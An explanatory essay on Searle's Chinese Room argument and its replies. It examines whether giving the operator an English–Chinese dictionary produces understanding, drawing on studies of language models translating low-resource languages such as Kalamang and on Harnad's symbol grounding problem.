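# The Chinese Room with an English–Chinese Dictionary: Does Linking Words to Things Produce Understanding?

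## What is the Chinese Room, and what does the person inside it lack?

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1980. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued over it ever since. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program that produces good answers is not enough for a computer to understand Chinese.

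In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues against what he calls strong AI, the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding. On this view, a suitably programmed computer literally understands the sentences it receives. He does not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for stating and testing hypotheses about the mind.

Searle had in mind programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Any reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no, although the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's program could also answer no, because his team had given it information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI held that such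 a program understood the story and that it explained how people understand stories. Searle thought Schank's work supported neither claim.

Others had put a person in the computer's place before Searle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a "paper machine", a chess program written in ordinary language that a person could carry out by hand without knowing chess, or even that the game was chess. In a 1961 short story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

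### The set-up

Searle cast himself as the person in the room, but anyone who doesn't know Chinese could take that role. This person, here called the operator, is a native English speaker who could not confidently tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or from meaningless squiggles.

People outside the room hand the operator a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which specify which characters to hand back in response to which others. The operator identifies every character by its shape alone, which is all Searle means when he calls the symbols "formal". The operator doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the characters handed back "answers", and the English rules "the program".

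Searle was vague about how the rules work. The philosopher Ned Block (1995) filled in the details in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. In his version, a blackboard in the room shows a number, say 17. When a slip of paper comes under the door, the operator takes book 17 from a shelf, looks up the squiggles on the slip, and reads an instruction that also depends on what is already on a scratch pad. The instruction might be to alter some marks on the pad, copy certain other squiggles onto a fresh slip, push that slip out, and change the number on the board to 193, which is the book the operator will use for the next slip. No step requires knowing what a squiggle means. The operator does the job of a computer's central processing unit, the chip that carries out instructions one at a time.

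Searle then adds, "just to complicate the story a little", that the same people also hand in stories and questions in English, which the operator answers in English. To a reader outside, the two sets of answers are equally good. The operator answers the English question about the burned hamburger by knowing what a hamburger is and what a customer is likely to do with a ruined one, but answers the Chinese version by looking up shapes. The English case serves as a control. The person, the brain and the quality of the answers are the same in both languages, so none of these can explain the difference between the two cases. When Searle asks what he has in the English case that he lacks in the Chinese one, his first and obvious answer is that he knows what the English sentences mean.

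### The argument and its terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the argument runs, slightly compressed:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The reasoning is valid. Premise 1 is a claim about *any* system, so a single exception is enough, which is why the details of Schank's programs don't matter to Searle. The word "thereby" is important, though. An operator who also took Chinese lessons in the evening would come to understand Chinese, but premise 2 would still hold because that understanding would come from the lessons, not the program.

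Searle denied only that a program is sufficient by itself for thinking. He did not argue that machines cannot think, although the argument is often taken that way. He considered brains to be machines that think, and he left open whether something made of other materials could think too.

A decade later, Searle put the case more abstractly in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990). He starts from three axioms: programs are syntactic, minds have semantics, and syntax neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it. He concludes that programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them. Syntax concerns the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining them, while semantics concerns what they mean. Syntax is enough for the operator to pick out the Chinese word for "hamburger" on a page and find in the rule book what to write when it turns up. But the operator does not know the word's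 referent, the kind of thing it stands for, which is a piece of minced beef in a bun. In Searle's terms, the part of the operator that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

The argument depends mainly on the third axiom, and Searle's support for it is a little inconsistent. He says the room demonstrates the axiom, but he also calls it a logical truth. If it is a logical truth, the room only illustrates it. Otherwise, the case for the axiom rests entirely on the room. Other critics object to the step from programs to machines that run them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers parodied this step: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient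 for making a cake. A running program is a physical process, with causal powers that a printed program lacks. Searle replies that the symbols as such can only cause the program's next step. Any further powers belong to the hardware, which strong AI treats as irrelevant.

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. A belief about a hamburger has it, and so does a desire for one, while a general, undirected anxiety does not. The word "hamburger" on a menu is about hamburgers too, but only because people who read menus take it that way. Its meaning is derived. Searle thinks that whatever meaning a computer's symbols have is of this second sort, and he illustrates it with a bored operator who decides to treat the characters as moves in a game of chess. Someone watching through the window decides that they are predictions about the stock market. Searle's point is that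 nothing in the shuffling of symbols makes the Chinese reading the right one. (Whether a long run of Chinese text really could pass for chess from start to finish is less clear than he makes it sound.)

Searle also uses this distinction to answer an objection recorded in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. Some critics pointed out that the characters in the room are Chinese and have meaning whether or not the operator knows it. Searle agreed that they have meaning for the Chinese speakers outside, but replied that understanding requires underived meaning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects the distinction. He holds that all intentionality is derived, in people as much as in machines, because ascribing beliefs to something is a way of predicting its behaviour.

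"Understanding" here means knowing what the words and sentences mean. Searle accepts that it comes in degrees. He understood English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all, but his argument needs only the clear cases of English and Chinese. In later work he tied understanding closely to consciousness. The 1980 argument does not establish that link, so a person can accept his conclusion that the operator doesn't understand Chinese without taking a view on consciousness.

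### What the operator does not know

Searle stipulates that the operator does not understand Chinese. He supposes that the operator starts with no Chinese, and that the people outside do not tell the operator what the three batches are. In 1990 he wrote explicitly that the operator could never come to understand Chinese in the room as described, because there is "no way that I can learn the meanings" of the symbols. He gives no separate argument that a patient operator could not work out some of the meanings from the patterns. Whether one could is a substantial question, and it leads to what the psychologist Stevan Harnad later called the symbol grounding problem.

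The stipulation makes sense because an operator who knew what the characters stood for could use knowledge of restaurants and hamburgers in producing the Chinese answers. It would then be hard to tell what the program alone had contributed.

But the stipulation also gives the operator an unusual deficit. The operator has presumably eaten hamburgers, can recognise one across a room, has a word for them, and can reason about what happens when they burn. The operator only lacks the knowledge of which Chinese symbols mean "hamburger", and one line of a bilingual dictionary would supply it.

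A computer running Schank's program lacks much more than the operator does. It has no first language in which it already understands stories, and no memories of restaurants. Searle doesn't think that supplying a missing fact about Chinese would make the computer understand. He attributes his own understanding of English to being an organism with a certain biological structure, which under the right conditions can produce perception, action, understanding and learning. Searle notes that the operator already has the right structure, but that memorising the program still won't teach him Chinese. The operator lacks information about what the characters stand for, whereas the computer, on Searle's account, lacks the causal powers of a brain, which that information might do nothing to supply.

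### The systems reply and the second mind

Many critics accept everything Searle says about the operator but deny that it settles the matter. According to the systems reply, which Searle associated with Berkeley, the operator is one part of a larger system that also contains the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of characters, and the whole system understands Chinese. Block points out that if a man called Bill has never sold uranium to North Korea, it does not follow that Bill's company never has. Similarly, if Bill does not understand Chinese, nothing follows about whether a system that includes him does. This exposes a gap in Searle's argument, but it does not show that the system understands Chinese, which needs separate support.

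Searle found it hard to take seriously the further claim that a person who doesn't understand Chinese could come to understand it in conjunction with some bits of paper. Dennett replied in The New York Review of Books that the powers belong to the whole system, and that nobody had credited the man with new ones. Searle's more interesting answer removes the paper by having the operator memorise the rule book and all the characters, do every calculation mentally, and leave the room to work outdoors. The operator now contains the whole system but still has no idea which sound or character means "hamburger". Searle concludes that the system cannot understand either, "because the system is just a part of him".

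That last step has the same weakness, in reverse, as the one it was meant to repair, because a part of a person can do things that the person cannot. In an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, modules in a fielder's brain solve the equations involved in catching a cricket ball, though the fielder could not solve them.

So there could be a second mind in the head of an operator who has memorised the room's rules. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) suggested this almost at once in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*. If the operator is Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out is Dr. Jekyll, everyone agrees that Hyde knows no Chinese. McCarthy argued that Jekyll does, provided that the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

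Block develops the idea by making the simulation a nine-to-five job. During working hours the operator does whatever the program dictates, apart from occasionally checking the time. If a passer-by speaks English, the operator asks them, in Chinese, to speak Chinese. At five o'clock the operator goes back to being an English speaker who is baffled by Chinese. If the simulated Chinese speaker decides one afternoon to become a magician, the plan has to wait until the next shift. But if the operator quits to become a magician, the Chinese speaker disappears. The Chinese speaker depends on the operator, but the two have different plans and, as the philosopher David Cole argued, different biographies. The answer to a question in Chinese about what the person in the room had for breakfast will not describe the operator's breakfast, so if anyone understands the question, it is someone other than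 the operator.

Searle anticipated a version of this argument. He said the only reason to believe that a subsystem understands Chinese is that a program produces good answers, and whether that is enough was the point in dispute. If it were enough, he saw no principled way to deny that stomachs understand too, since they can also be described as processing information.

Each side accuses the other of begging the question, and an exchange in Hayes, Harnad and colleagues' *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (1992) makes it fairly clear why. The computer scientist Donald Perlis complains that Searle offers no argument against a second mind, only his disbelief in it. Harnad, who defends Searle, concedes that the argument is not a proof. He takes it to show that a plausible-looking thesis has an implausible consequence, and he thinks people believe in the second mind only because they need it to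 save the thesis. Patrick Hayes argues instead that the operator's ignorance is irrelevant, because an operator who reads the rules, gets bored and may stop for a nap is only simulating a computer that runs the program, not running it. Hayes must then explain why it matters what carries out the steps, and Block saw no reason why a conscious operator could not genuinely implement the program.

Searle's case shows that a person can run the program without coming to understand Chinese. It leaves open whether running the program creates something else that does understand. The operator's testimony is excellent evidence about the operator but poor evidence about this other mind, which the operator would, by hypothesis, know nothing of. However, the good answers are nearly all the evidence that such a mind exists. Block is half-sympathetic to Searle here. He doubts that the Chinese system would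 be conscious, and he allows that if intentionality requires consciousness, as Searle argued on other grounds, then Searle's conclusion about the room has the support it needs.

### Lifting the stipulation

Now change one thing. Keep the room, the operator and the rule book, so that the same characters still go out in response to the same characters coming in, but let the operator find out what they stand for. Put an English–Chinese dictionary on the desk. Or put a photograph of a hamburger next to the word for it, or cut a window in the wall so that the operator can see the hamburgers people are writing about. It is a natural change to make, since the operator's ignorance was a stipulation to begin with. (The better-known robot reply gives a camera and limbs to the computer instead.)

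Three questions come up about the altered room, and they are easy to run together:

- Does the operator now understand the Chinese?
- Does the system of operator, rule book and notes understand it?
- Does a computer that runs the same program understand it?

The operator has a lifetime of experience with English and with hamburgers, and can use all of it when reading the dictionary. It is harder to say whether the dictionary helps the system understand Chinese. No rule in the rule book requires the operator to consult it, and the answers would be the same without it. The dictionary can't explain any understanding the system already had, and if the system had none, we would need to decide whether a book the program never uses is part of the system.

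Searle originally argued that a computer running the program has nothing the operator lacks, so if the operator doesn't understand Chinese by running it, neither does the computer. With the dictionary, however, the operator understands the English half of each entry, which a computer running the same program may not. So even if the operator comes to understand Chinese this way, we can't conclude that the computer does too.

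## Does an English–Chinese dictionary give the operator an understanding of Chinese?

An English–Chinese dictionary pairs English words with Chinese ones, which seems to be exactly what the operator lacks. How much it helps depends on how it is used. The operator might keep it beside the rule book and go on following the rules. The operator might instead use it in place of the rule book, translating each question into English, thinking of an answer and translating that back into Chinese. Or the programmers might copy its entries into the program as data. Searle's restaurant story can illustrate all three cases.

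### Six entries and a burnt hamburger

A shortened version of the story in Chinese might read 一个人去餐馆点了一个汉堡包。汉堡包烤焦了。他没付钱就走了。 ("A man went to a restaurant and ordered a hamburger. The hamburger was burnt. He left without paying.") The question that follows is 他吃汉堡包了吗？ ("Did he eat the hamburger?"), and the rule book's answer is 没吃 ("No", or more literally "not eat").

Suppose the dictionary has six entries:

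| English | Chinese |
|---|---|
| restaurant | 餐馆 |
| hamburger | 汉堡包 |
| order | 点 |
| burnt | 焦 |
| eat | 吃 |
| not | 没 |

The operator searches the story for these shapes. (An English–Chinese dictionary is sorted by English word, which hardly matters with six entries, but with sixty thousand the operator would want them sorted by character.) The result is roughly "… restaurant order … hamburger. Hamburger … burnt … . … not …", followed by "… eat hamburger …?"

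This is a dreadful translation, but someone who has been to restaurants can work out much of the story. Somebody ordered a hamburger, it was burnt, and the people outside are asking something about eating. The operator can't tell what failed to happen in the last sentence, because the dictionary has no entry for paying. The answer, "not eat", still makes sense, and the operator would probably have guessed it. As in the English half of Searle's set-up, the operator has to infer the answer from knowing about restaurants, and six dictionary entries are enough to begin applying that knowledge to the Chinese.

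Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and the scale can continue down past his English, French and German to a person who knows six words and can make a good guess. He says the computer's understanding, in contrast to his partial understanding of German, "is zero". The dictionary therefore gives the operator some understanding of Chinese, and Searle can hardly object that six words are too few.

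He could object that the operator understands this story but not Chinese, since a new story would be squiggles again if someone took the dictionary away. This objection no longer applies once the operator has memorised the entries, which takes a few minutes for six words. In Searle's answer to the systems reply, by contrast, the operator memorises the whole rule book and still has no idea which character means "hamburger", something the operator could learn by memorising one line of a dictionary.

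A longer dictionary would fill many of the gaps, but some problems would remain. Chinese writers leave no spaces between words, so the operator has to work out where each one starts and ends. The first two characters of 汉堡包 ("hamburger") are also the Chinese name for Hamburg, and 包 by itself can mean "bag" or "bun". The character 点, which means "order" in the story, also means "o'clock", "dot" and "a little", so a man who comes in at three (三点) may seem to have ordered three of something. Idioms are worse, because the operator may not notice the mistake. For example, 吃醋 literally means "eat vinegar", which makes sense in a restaurant, but the idiom means "be jealous".

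Grammar causes a similar problem. Suppose the dictionary also has entries for "customer", "manager" and "scold", and the operator receives 顾客被经理骂了. The operator can translate this only as "customer … manager scold …", and after reading about a burnt hamburger will naturally assume that the customer scolded the manager. The character 被 shows that the manager scolded the customer. Without knowing that character, the operator guesses from what usually happens in restaurants and gets the meaning wrong.

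Good dictionaries do list several senses for a word, along with common phrases and grammatical words like 被. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, give some idea of how much such extras matter. They used GPT-4o, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots), to translate 337 sentences into English from Manchu, a critically endangered language of north-east China. An automatic measure scored how close each translation was in meaning to a reference translation, with 100 as a perfect match. With no help, the model averaged 34. Definitions of the words in each sentence raised this to 59, explanations of the suffixes to 60, and common phrases to 61. The entries gave every sense of a word and left the model to choose between them. It also had to decide, for example, whether *tere* was the word for "that" or a form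 of the verb "sit". Plain word meanings accounted for nearly all of the gain. A language model isn't a person in a room, but the result suggests that the operator's six crude entries are the right place to start.

### Reading someone else's conversation

With the dictionary beside the rule book, the operator knows roughly what the story is about, what the question was and what answer went out, but still has no influence over the answer.

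Suppose the operator is a vegetarian, the people outside ask 你喜欢吃汉堡包吗？ ("Do you like eating hamburgers?"), and the rule book gives the answer 喜欢 ("I do"). Without the dictionary, the operator would copy out the characters and not notice a problem. An entry for "like" lets the operator see that the answer is false, at least if it is supposed to be about the operator, but the operator still has to send it.

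As with the question about breakfast, Cole would say that the answer is not about the operator. In *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, William Rapaport reports another of Cole's reasons, which is that someone else could replace Searle in the room while the Chinese conversation continued. The new operator might love hamburgers or never have seen one, and the answer would still be 喜欢. Cole calls whoever does understand the Chinese a "virtual person".

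The dictionary doesn't make the answers any more the operator's own. The replacement could use the same dictionary and follow the conversation just as well. Both would be like someone watching a foreign film with subtitles, who may understand every line without having written or spoken any of them. If understanding is knowing what the words and sentences mean, they have some of it, but they can't say what they think in Chinese, as a Chinese speaker can. If Cole's virtual person exists, the dictionary only lets the operator follow that person's conversation.

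Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Buffalo, disagrees with Cole about the operator. He thinks the operator already understands Chinese, by carrying out a process that understands it, but doesn't know this. He compares the operator to a student who follows a complicated set of instructions for turning pairs of numbers into other numbers. The student is computing greatest common divisors, even though nobody has told her so and she doesn't know what a greatest common divisor is.

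His other comparison is a Korean scholar who talks eloquently about certain plays without knowing that they are Korean translations of Shakespeare. According to Rapaport, the scholar understands Shakespeare but doesn't understand that he does. If the operator is like this, a dictionary would only reveal an understanding of Chinese that the operator already had.

The scholar's case is less like the room than it looks. He doesn't know where the plays came from, but he knows what happens in them, and if someone asks him in Korean why Hamlet hesitates, he can answer. Without a dictionary, the operator can't answer when asked in English what became of the hamburger. The student's case has a different weakness. A person can compute a greatest common divisor without knowing what one is, but Searle and his critics disagree about whether anyone can understand a story in this unwitting way. Jahren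 (1990) similarly objects in *Can semantics be syntactic?* that Rapaport's case persuades only because it takes the basis of strong AI for granted.

The scholar is a much better model for the operator who has a dictionary. He needs no English to understand Shakespeare's plays, because a translator has put them into a language he already understands, though he may miss the puns. In the same way, the operator can come to understand a Chinese story before understanding much Chinese.

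### Translating instead of following rules

Without the rule book, the operator looks up the question in the dictionary, decides in English that the man didn't eat the hamburger, and looks up the words for a reply. The people outside are now having a conversation with the operator. The answer comes from the operator's own knowledge of restaurants, and if they ask whether the operator likes hamburgers, they will get a truthful answer.

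The conversation is likely to be awkward, because writing with a dictionary is harder than reading with one. Chinese speakers usually answer a yes-or-no question by repeating the verb, with or without a negative. An operator who looks up "not" and "eat" in the six-entry dictionary will write 没吃, which happens to be right. A fuller dictionary would also list 不 under "not", and 不吃 means that the man doesn't or won't eat it. The list of words doesn't show the operator which one to choose.

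In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) put a real person in nearly this position. Their linguist was a native English speaker with no significant knowledge of Kanuri, a language spoken in and around north-east Nigeria. He had a Kanuri–English dictionary and a 373-page grammar with example sentences. To translate each of 102 English sentences, he worked out the grammatical structure, looked up a Kanuri word for each part, found the relevant sections of the grammar, and adjusted the endings and the word order.

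Kanuri speakers then compared each of his sentences with a native speaker's translation, without knowing which was which, and chose the more fluent. To test the meaning, Kanuri speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer to the original. On a scale where 100 means the judges couldn't tell his work from a native speaker's, the linguist scored about 12 for fluency and 27 for meaning. The language model GPT-4.1, working from the dictionary and the grammar's example sentences, scored about 15 and 29. These differences are too small to mean much. In one of the large errors, a sentence about using tobacco flowers to colour teeth was translated back into English as one about bitter tomatoes.

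The Kanuri sentences were long and difficult, and the operator would do better with "Did he eat the hamburger?" Still, a professional linguist with far better reference books than the operator's did not come close to passing for a native speaker, and Searle stipulates that his operator does pass. The operator who translates gives the worst answers of any operator in this section, despite having the best claim to be talking to the people outside.

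This operator is also no longer running the program, because the rule book, which was the program, is gone. What the operator understands by translating is not evidence about what a computer would understand by following the rules, so it has no direct bearing on strong AI.

### Copying the dictionary into the program

The programmers could instead make the dictionary part of the program by adding its entries to the rule book as data, with rules for using them. For example, when 汉堡包 appears, the operator might have to find the string of letters listed next to it, go to the page headed with that string, and use what is there to choose the answer. The page headed "hamburger" might contain facts about food and what people do when it is burnt. Unlike the dictionary that lies unused beside the rule book, this one could change the answers, and might well improve them.

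An operator who carries out these rules by hand will now repeatedly see English words next to Chinese ones, and will soon know what many of the characters mean. Running the program seems to have taught the operator some Chinese.

Whether the operator learns Chinese from the dictionary depends on how the programmers wrote the entries. In a standard code, a computer stores "hamburger" as the numbers 104, 97, 109, 98, 117, 114, 103, 101, 114, one for each letter. Suppose the rule book contains those numbers wherever the English word appeared. The same program makes the same matches and produces the same answers, but the operator learns nothing about hamburgers unless they recognise the code. So the operator learned Chinese only because some of the data happened to be legible, which makes no difference to how the program works.

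Rapaport would say that a program gains something from such data. In *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (2007), he argues that a system can link two sets of symbols and use one set as the meanings of the other. He describes finding diagrams from a Japanese research project, in a notation he knew well but with Japanese words at the important points. He could have manipulated the diagrams, but he didn't know what they meant, and he says he felt like Searle in the room. He decided that he lacked a link between the Japanese words and his own concepts.

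A Japanese–English dictionary would have given him that link, because he already had the concepts and English words for them. Rapaport argues that we understand one set of symbols by interpreting it in terms of another that we already understand. As he explains in *Yes, She Was!* (Rapaport, 2010), this can't go on for ever, so a system has to understand some set in terms of itself. He thinks that this last kind of understanding consists only of relations among the symbols, and that a computer could therefore have it too.

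On this account, the dictionary's value to the program depends on whether the program already understood any English. Searle and Rapaport could agree on that, but they would disagree about whether a program can ever understand English. The same point applies to Cole's example of a program that holds separate conversations in Chinese and Korean, with no information passing between them. When asked in Korean whether it understands Chinese, the program replies that it doesn't. Rapaport answers that if the two halves could share information, the system would eventually realise that it understood both languages. A Korean–Chinese dictionary would be one way to share it, but it would connect the system's understanding of each language, if it had any, rather than create it.

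### An operator who reads only Hungarian

In a control case, the operator is a woman who reads only Hungarian, and the rules are translated into Hungarian so that she can follow them. The Chinese story, the Chinese answers and the English–Chinese dictionary are unchanged.

She answers the questions as well as the English-speaking operator did. When she looks up 焦 in the dictionary, she finds "burnt", which means nothing to her. She has learned that one unfamiliar shape goes with another, and the rule book was already full of such facts. Even if she memorised all six entries, or sixty thousand, and could quickly replace Chinese characters with English words, she would still not know that anything in the story was burnt.

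She does learn one thing from the dictionary. The Hungarian word for a hamburger is "hamburger", so that entry is as useful to her as it is to an English speaker. This is an accident of the example, but it helps show that she learns from the dictionary just where she already understood the English word.

Nothing about the dictionary has changed between the two operators, so it can't be the dictionary alone that produced the first operator's understanding. The English speaker knew what "burnt" meant and could carry that knowledge across to 焦. The Hungarian speaker had no such knowledge to carry. She could get it with a second dictionary, from English to Hungarian, and look up each character in two steps. However many dictionaries we line up in this way, they help only if the last one ends in a language that she understands. (What she could do with a dictionary that defines Chinese words only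 in Chinese is a separate problem.)

This also explains why a single line of the dictionary lets the operator in the original room work out so much about 汉堡包. All of it, such as that people send a hamburger back when it is burnt, comes from years of eating hamburgers and talking to other people, not from the dictionary.

### Does the dictionary refute Searle?

An operator who learns Chinese from the dictionary does not refute Searle's argument. Searle needs only one case of someone running the program without thereby coming to understand Chinese, and the operator without a dictionary is still such a case. An operator who reads the dictionary also gets that understanding from the dictionary rather than the program, just as one who took evening lessons would get it from the lessons.

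Strong AI requires that anything that runs the program come to understand Chinese. The version in which the dictionary is part of the program does not meet this requirement, though a defender of strong AI could cite it because an English-speaking operator picks up Chinese by running it, with no outside help. The Hungarian operator runs the same program, English entries included, and does not come to understand Chinese. Nor does an English speaker whose rule book contains the number codes.

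Adding more entries or more languages won't help. The programmers could replace any readable text in the data with arbitrary codes throughout without changing what the program does, and an operator working with the codes would be as ignorant of Chinese as Searle's operator. Only the instructions have to be in a language the operator can read. Like Searle's original argument, though, this reply shows only that the operator need not understand Chinese. Supporters of the systems reply never thought the operator had to, and they can say the same about a program that includes a dictionary.

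The variant partly answers a question that Searle raises about knowing what sentences mean: "why couldn't we give it to a machine". Most of what the operator lacked was a list of words, which we can easily give a machine. But the list worked for the operator because the operator already understood English, and we would need to know what could play that role for the machine.

### Learning Kalamang from a book

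The closest real experiment to giving the operator a dictionary involves Kalamang, a Papuan language with almost no presence on the web. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues released a test called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a person or a language model translates between Kalamang and English using reference materials. *Cartridges* (2025), a later paper on handling long texts, lists these materials as a comprehensive grammar of Kalamang, 375 pairs of sentences in Kalamang and English, and a bilingual word list. Because the models' training data contained essentially no Kalamang, they started in much the same position as Searle's operator.

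Tanzer's team scored the translations with chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. According to Shaw and colleagues, the best model scored 45.8 when translating from English into Kalamang, and a linguist scored 57.0 on the same task. The grammar was too long for the models of the time to take in all at once. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read the whole book, scored 59.1, slightly better than the linguist.

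The comparison with a human is rough. Aycock, Stap and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) that the test had only 50 sentences in each direction, most of them short and easy, and that the linguist may have learned from the test sentences while working through them. The grammar was also a poor textbook, because its author wrote it to describe the language to other linguists rather than to teach it.

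Aycock and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the book were doing the work. They separated its example sentences and word pairs from its grammatical explanations, which make up about four-fifths of the text, and gave different combinations to a smaller Gemini model. They scored the results with chrF++, a version of the measure that also takes some account of word order:

| What the model had to work with | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
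|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs from the book | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book and word list | 38.3 | 39.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The word list alone more than doubled the model's scores. Once the model had the examples, the explanations added little, and they added nothing when it was translating into English. The whole book had a small advantage when the model was translating from English, but this seems to come from vocabulary. Across all the combinations, the score rose steadily with the proportion of the test's words that appeared in the material, and the explanations gave no significant benefit beyond that.

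Aycock and colleagues also tried translating without a language model, by looking up each word and writing down its counterpart. This scored 18.9 into Kalamang and 18.2 into English, about ten points less than the model achieved with a word list. The lookup procedure is rather like the Hungarian operator, who can only swap one column for the other. The model added something to the word list that the procedure could not. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) offers an explanation for translation into widely used languages: the model is already good at producing the target language, so it can build a sensible sentence once it has the meanings of the source words.

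More recent work supports the same conclusion. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained small models to make better use of dictionary entries, sentence pairs and grammar passages by rewarding them for good translations from and into other languages. They then tested the models on Kalamang, training a separate copy of the model for each condition. For translation from English, one model scored 34.6 on chrF with all three kinds of help, 33.2 without the grammar, 27.3 without the sentence pairs, 26.3 without the dictionary, and 17.0 with none of them. For translation into English, removing the sentence pairs lowered the score more than removing the dictionary, so dictionaries don't always matter most. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of this kind of research, calls the translations into English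 that models produce from a dictionary and a grammar "almost usable".

Šnajdr and colleagues also give an example of translation with and without the reference materials, using a Kalamang sentence that means Rustam wanted to bathe but felt cold. With the materials, their model wrote "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold." Without them, it wrote "Rustam sees and hears the sound," which is good English, but only the name comes from the original.

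These scores measure translation, so they can't show whether a model understands Kalamang. We can assume that Tanzer's linguist understood the English sentences, so it is reasonable to think that the linguist came to understand some Kalamang. We can't assume that the models understand English, because that is the kind of question the Chinese Room was supposed to answer. The experiments do show that a dictionary greatly helps a system translate if it is already good at English, whether or not it understands English.

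As well as ordinary Manchu sentences, Pei and colleagues tested models on sentences whose letters they had replaced using a cipher, so that the models could not rely on any Manchu learned in training. Most of the models' ability to translate depended on the material supplied with the question. The cipher reproduces the operator's ignorance of Chinese, but the definitions were still in plain English. Enciphering the definitions as well would not be hard, and would bring the experiment closer to the Hungarian case. The dictionary would then pair one set of unknown marks with another, and it should be useless unless the model could break the cipher from patterns in the text.

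## What can be learned from Chinese text alone?

A monolingual dictionary defines Chinese words in Chinese, which the operator doesn't understand. If the operator looks up 汉堡包, the entry contains only other Chinese characters, and looking those up leads to more characters.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad compared learning Chinese from a monolingual dictionary to riding a merry-go-round that never stops at a meaning. He used the comparison to explain the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols could have meaning that belongs to the system itself and is not merely derived. Explaining a symbol with more symbols doesn't solve the problem, because those symbols need meanings too. Harnad treated Searle's room as another example of the same problem.

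Harnad's dictionary case has two versions. In one, an adult has to learn Chinese as a second language from the dictionary alone. Harnad calls this difficult, though people who decipher ancient scripts and secret codes do something very similar. In the other, the learner has to acquire Chinese as a first language, again from the dictionary alone. He thinks this is impossible, and that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position.

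Knowing a first language helps the operator guess what a text could be about. Leafing through the dictionary, the operator might notice twelve words that end in 月. The first three begin with 一, 二 and 三, which have one, two and three strokes. An English speaker will soon suspect that these are numbers and wonder what comes in twelves. If 月 means "month", it should appear in dates, followed by a second number no higher than thirty-one, and it does. A learner with no language and no experience of the world could notice the twelve words, and even the limit of thirty-one, but would have no idea what they meant.

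Harnad's two versions differ in two ways, because his codebreakers have a first language and a life outside the text, and his second learner has neither. Experience may matter more than language here. Someone who grew up without language but had watched the moon wax and wane might still make some progress in working out 月 (which also means "moon").

### Going round in circles

Harnad later worked with mathematicians and computer scientists in Montreal to find out how much of a dictionary a reader has to know before the rest becomes useful. In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues treat each word as a point and draw an arrow from every word in a definition to the word being defined. If the dictionary defines "fruit" as "eatable thing", arrows run from "eatable" and "thing" to "fruit".

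They illustrate this with a dictionary of fifteen English words. Eight of these need only each other for their definitions, so they make a complete dictionary by themselves. Here they are in Chinese, with a translation that the operator doesn't get:

| Word | Definition | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 好 | 不 坏 | good: not bad |
| 坏 | 不 好 | bad: not good |
| 亮 | 不 暗 | light: not dark |
| 暗 | 不 亮 | dark: not light |
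| 可食 | 好 | eatable: good |
| 水果 | 可食 东西 | fruit: eatable thing |
| 东西 | 东西 | thing: thing |
| 不 | 不 | not: not |

(A real dictionary would not define "thing" as "thing", but it would probably take the reader back there after a few more steps.)

Assume that a reader learns a word from the dictionary only by knowing every word in its definition. Start with a set $U$ of words that the reader knows in some other way. Add every word whose definition uses only words in $U$, and then do the same with the larger set. If $N(v)$ is the set of words in the definition of $v$, one round of this is

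$$R(U) = U \cup \{v : N(v) \subseteq U\}.$$

When another round adds no new words, the words collected are the *reachable set* of $U$. If this set contains every word in the dictionary, $U$ is a *grounding set*.

Suppose someone tells the operator what 坏, 亮, 不 and 东西 mean. In the first round, the operator learns 好 ("not bad") and 暗 ("not light"). In the second round, the operator uses 好 to learn 可食, and in the third, uses 可食 and 东西 to learn 水果. The operator now knows all eight words, so the four starting words are a grounding set.

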